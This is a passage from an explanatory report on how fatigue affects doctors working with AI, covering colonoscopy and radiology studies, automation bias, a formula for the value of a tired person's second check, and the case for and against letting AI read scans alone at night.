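In simulations, the system that planned ahead did better than four earlier methods. On one set of everyday pictures, it averaged 74.0% accuracy across all possible divisions of the work, compared with 71.0% for the best of the others. On slides of colon tissue, the advantage was only about one percentage point. When the simulated person stayed above 80% accuracy, sharing the work was no better than leaving it all to the person or all to the AI.

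Some of the simulated people tired very quickly: their accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with a real pattern from a 1997 study, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. The much larger English screening data showed no such decline, so even this pattern may not be typical.

### Does AI help more late in the day?

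AI might help people most after they have been working for hours, because they then have more room to improve. Two colonoscopy studies tested this and reached opposite conclusions, though both took place during the day. Both studies measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reanalysed two randomised colonoscopy trials from Wuhan with 1,780 patients. One type of AI marked possible growths on the screen, and another monitored how the doctor withdrew the camera, since hurrying leaves parts of the bowel unseen. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) compared 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, about half of them done with AI that marks growths.

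| | Early in the session or day | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, no AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Wuhan, AI that points out growths | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Wuhan, AI that monitors withdrawal | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Wuhan, both types | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| Montreal, no AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Montreal, AI that points out growths | 49.9% | 39.9% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that AI can overcome the decline in performance late in the day, but Huang and colleagues conclude that AI's benefit disappears later in the day, possibly because doctors stop responding to repeated alerts.

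The results are more similar than these conclusions suggest. In both cities, when the AI only pointed out growths, doctors' adenoma detection rate was about ten percentage points lower in late examinations than in early ones, although the drop in Wuhan could have been due to chance. The results differ mainly for doctors without AI, who got much worse in late examinations in Wuhan but not in Montreal. In Wuhan, the detection rate stayed steady only in the groups with the withdrawal monitor, which suggests that doctors missed adenomas late in the session because they hurried. If so, a tool that slows people down may help more than one that adds alerts.

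Neither study randomly assigned patients to early or late examinations. In Wuhan, a smaller share of the late patients had come for screening (56% compared with 64%), so differences between the two groups of patients could explain part of the decline.

### Do tired people check less?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways automation bias causes errors. People overlook problems that an automated system failed to flag, and they follow its advice when the advice is wrong. A tired doctor might do both more often, because checking takes effort.

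Research on related conditions gives only partial support. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip checks when under mental load. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which they relied on it less.

Lack of sleep can make people more careful about checking an automated aid. In one lab experiment, 32 engineering students managed faults in a simulated life-support system with an aid that eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it in the early morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The students spent longer checking the aid at night, but they also found the work harder and responded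 more slowly to a side task. They had only one main job, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could fail. A radiologist with a queue of scans and a ringing telephone may not be able to put in the same effort.

Night staff may also rely on AI because they are inexperienced or alone. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee family doctors in Germany said that language models were more useful when they had no colleague to ask, but that they were then also more likely to accept a suggestion without checking it enough. According to the limbic, a medical news site, a Sydney hospital left its radiology department entirely to trainees after 4 p.m. Of the almost 11,000 after-hours CT reports the trainees wrote in 2019, 3.4% contained a significant error. The Sydney radiologists proposed AI as a remedy but did not test it.

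Inexperienced readers seem to benefit from AI, though it may sometimes lead them to more false positives. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI raised their sensitivity from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could have been due to chance. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the three less experienced readers improved on both measures. Inexperienced doctors often work at night, but neither study tested people then, so the results don't show how much AI helps these doctors when they are tired.

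### Five years of lung-clot software

The largest record of doctors using AI around the clock comes from an American hospital system that introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked 117,063 scans signed by 389 radiologists. About a third of the 62,915 scans taken after the software arrived came from the night shift, 11 p.m. to 7 a.m.

Radiologists overruled 30% of the software's positive flags in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. They could also have been reluctant to disagree because they feared being sued for a missed clot.

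If automation bias were much stronger at night, radiologists should overrule fewer flags then. They overruled 18.5% of flags on scans taken by day, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night, but the differences were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests the true gap between day and night could be anywhere from about zero to six percentage points.

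These shifts refer to when the hospital took the scan, not when the radiologist signed the report. The diagnosis came an average of 3.7 hours after the order, so a rested radiologist may have signed the report for a scan taken at 5 a.m. The comparison could therefore understate the effect of tiredness.

How often radiologists agree with the software does not show how accurate they are. A fall in their rejection rate from 30% to 12% could mean they have become more accurate or less. Suppose the software raises 100 flags a month, and radiologists reject 30 at first and 12 later. If 12 of the flags are false alarms, the radiologists were dismissing at least 18 real clots at first, and agreeing more often has made them more accurate. If 30 are false alarms, they may have been right every time at first, and they now accept at least 18 false alarms.

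How often radiologists agree with the software does not show whether they looked at the image it highlighted. Those who viewed the highlighted image for only 8% of the flags agreed with the software 81% of the time, the same as those who viewed it for 45%. Radiologists with viewing rates between those two agreed more often.

Follow-up scans help only a little. Of the patients rescanned within 30 days after a radiologist rejected a flag, 31% had a clot that both the radiologist and the software detected. But the percentages imply only about 26 such patients, and some of the clots may have formed after the first scan. To find out whether the radiologists improved, rested experts would have to review a sample of the original scans.

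### What the second check is worth

The main argument for keeping a tired person on duty is that the person may catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI misses *a* of every 100 real problems, the number still missed after a person's check is

*M* = *a* × [1 − *c* × (1 − *h*)]

where *c* is the share of scans that the person properly checks and *h* is the share of problems the person misses when checking. The formula assumes that the person is no more likely than usual to miss the problems that the AI missed. With an AI that misses 6 in 100, the results are as follows.

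| | Checks 80% of scans | Checks 50% | Checks none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person misses 10% when checking | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Person misses 15% when checking | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

Fatigue adds about 1.6 misses if it makes the person check half the scans instead of 80%, but only about 0.2 if it makes them 50% more likely to miss a problem. A hospital that keeps staff on duty as a safeguard should therefore measure how often they check, for example by having them record their own reading before they see the AI's. This takes longer, and if staff don't have the time, the hospital is paying them for checks they don't do.

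### The case for a full takeover at night

A takeover would be faster, because nobody would have to wait for a radiologist. Assistance may save little time. The lung-clot software was supposed to move urgent scans up the queue, but the typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of the flagged scans when the alert arrived. The average time to a diagnosis did not fall.

Staff who don't work nights can also sleep normally, which should help them the next day. Wu and colleagues write that the Shanghai hospital where night reports needed no more corrections than daytime ones gives its junior radiologists 24 hours off before each night shift and 48 hours off after it. Other staff have to cover that time, so a hospital could use AI for some of its nights and give this much rest around the others.

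The best large-scale figures for letting AI work alone come from breast screening, which is daytime work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* models what would have happened if radiologists had not read the 56.7% of mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled. But radiologists actually read every mammogram, so nobody tested this arrangement in practice. Radiologists would also still have read the harder cases, whereas a full takeover at night would leave even the hardest emergencies to the AI.

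Letting AI take over may reduce staffing needs less than expected. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that replacing one of the two people who read each mammogram in Norway with AI would halve the time spent on screening, but have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload. Similarly, a hospital might still need a radiologist at night to do ultrasound examinations and advise surgeons.

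### The case against

Letting AI take over removes the second check, and an AI repeats a systematic mistake on every similar patient until someone notices. Aviation researchers raised much the same concern about leaving one pilot alone during the cruise.

People could also lose the skill they need when the AI fails. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that a system can improve performance now while weakening what people can do without it, but does not measure any loss of skill. In the experiment with the life-support system, students who had used the more automated aid had more trouble going back to manual work at night than by day. They had used the aid for only two hours, so they were probably just having trouble readjusting, and the experiment does not show how years without practice would affect people's skills. The risk is greater for radiology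 trainees, because reading emergency scans at night is part of how they learn.

The law is another obstacle to letting AI take over. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring people to oversee medical decisions made by AI, though it says the rules might eventually allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone. Article 14 obliges providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), but awareness is a weak safeguard for someone working through a long queue of scans in the middle of the night.

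### Moving the check to the morning

A hospital could avoid some of these problems by having the AI give a preliminary answer at night and a rested radiologist read every scan in the morning. Many hospitals already handle trainees' reports this way. If the hospital used the AI in the table, a morning reader who missed 10% of problems would leave 0.6 in 100 undetected, fewer than a tired colleague would leave after checking 80% of the scans overnight.

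Until morning, however, six in 100 patients with a real problem would have a wrong answer. That may be acceptable for a hairline fracture but not for a stroke, so the hospital would still need someone on call for the most urgent conditions. The review also has to happen every day. In Sydney, consultants found the trainees' errors on the next business day, which could mean Monday for a scan done on Friday night.

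Hospitals could also relax the checks gradually as evidence builds up. For example, a doctor could approve every AI answer for the first 100 patients, review the answers afterwards until the 500th patient, and then check only a weekly sample.

These numbers are small for detecting rare mistakes. If the AI made a harmful error with one patient in 200, a hospital would have a 61% chance of seeing no such errors in the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of seeing none in 500. Those numbers may be enough for minor skin complaints, but a hospital that planned to leave brain scans to an AI would need far more cases at each stage. It should also count night cases separately, since 500 good results at noon are weak evidence of how well the AI works at 4 a.m.

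### Records of who is tired

A system that adapts to fatigue needs data about the people it works with. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of each expert's mistakes to monitor them, and recommend using the records only to decide who takes a case. They also want experts to be able to overrule the system, because otherwise a faulty model could take over more cases whenever it classified a person as unreliable.

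A manager with a chart of each radiologist's errors by hour might use it to set pay or choose whom to dismiss. The chart would often be misleading, since people who get harder cases make more errors. Staff who feared being judged by it might stop reporting mistakes or admitting that they were tired. Pilots already have similar reasons not to report fatigue.

The simulations suggest that a hospital could get most of the benefit with much less personal data. In Mou's experiments, tracking a worker's recent mistakes added little once the system accounted for the usual pattern over a session. While in use, Zhang's system tracks only how many cases each person has read. It averaged 76.9% accuracy when trained on one simulated person's exact pattern of fatigue and 76.2% when trained on a wide range of patterns. If real people are similar, a hospital could set its rules from pooled department figures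 and delete each person's count at the end of the shift.
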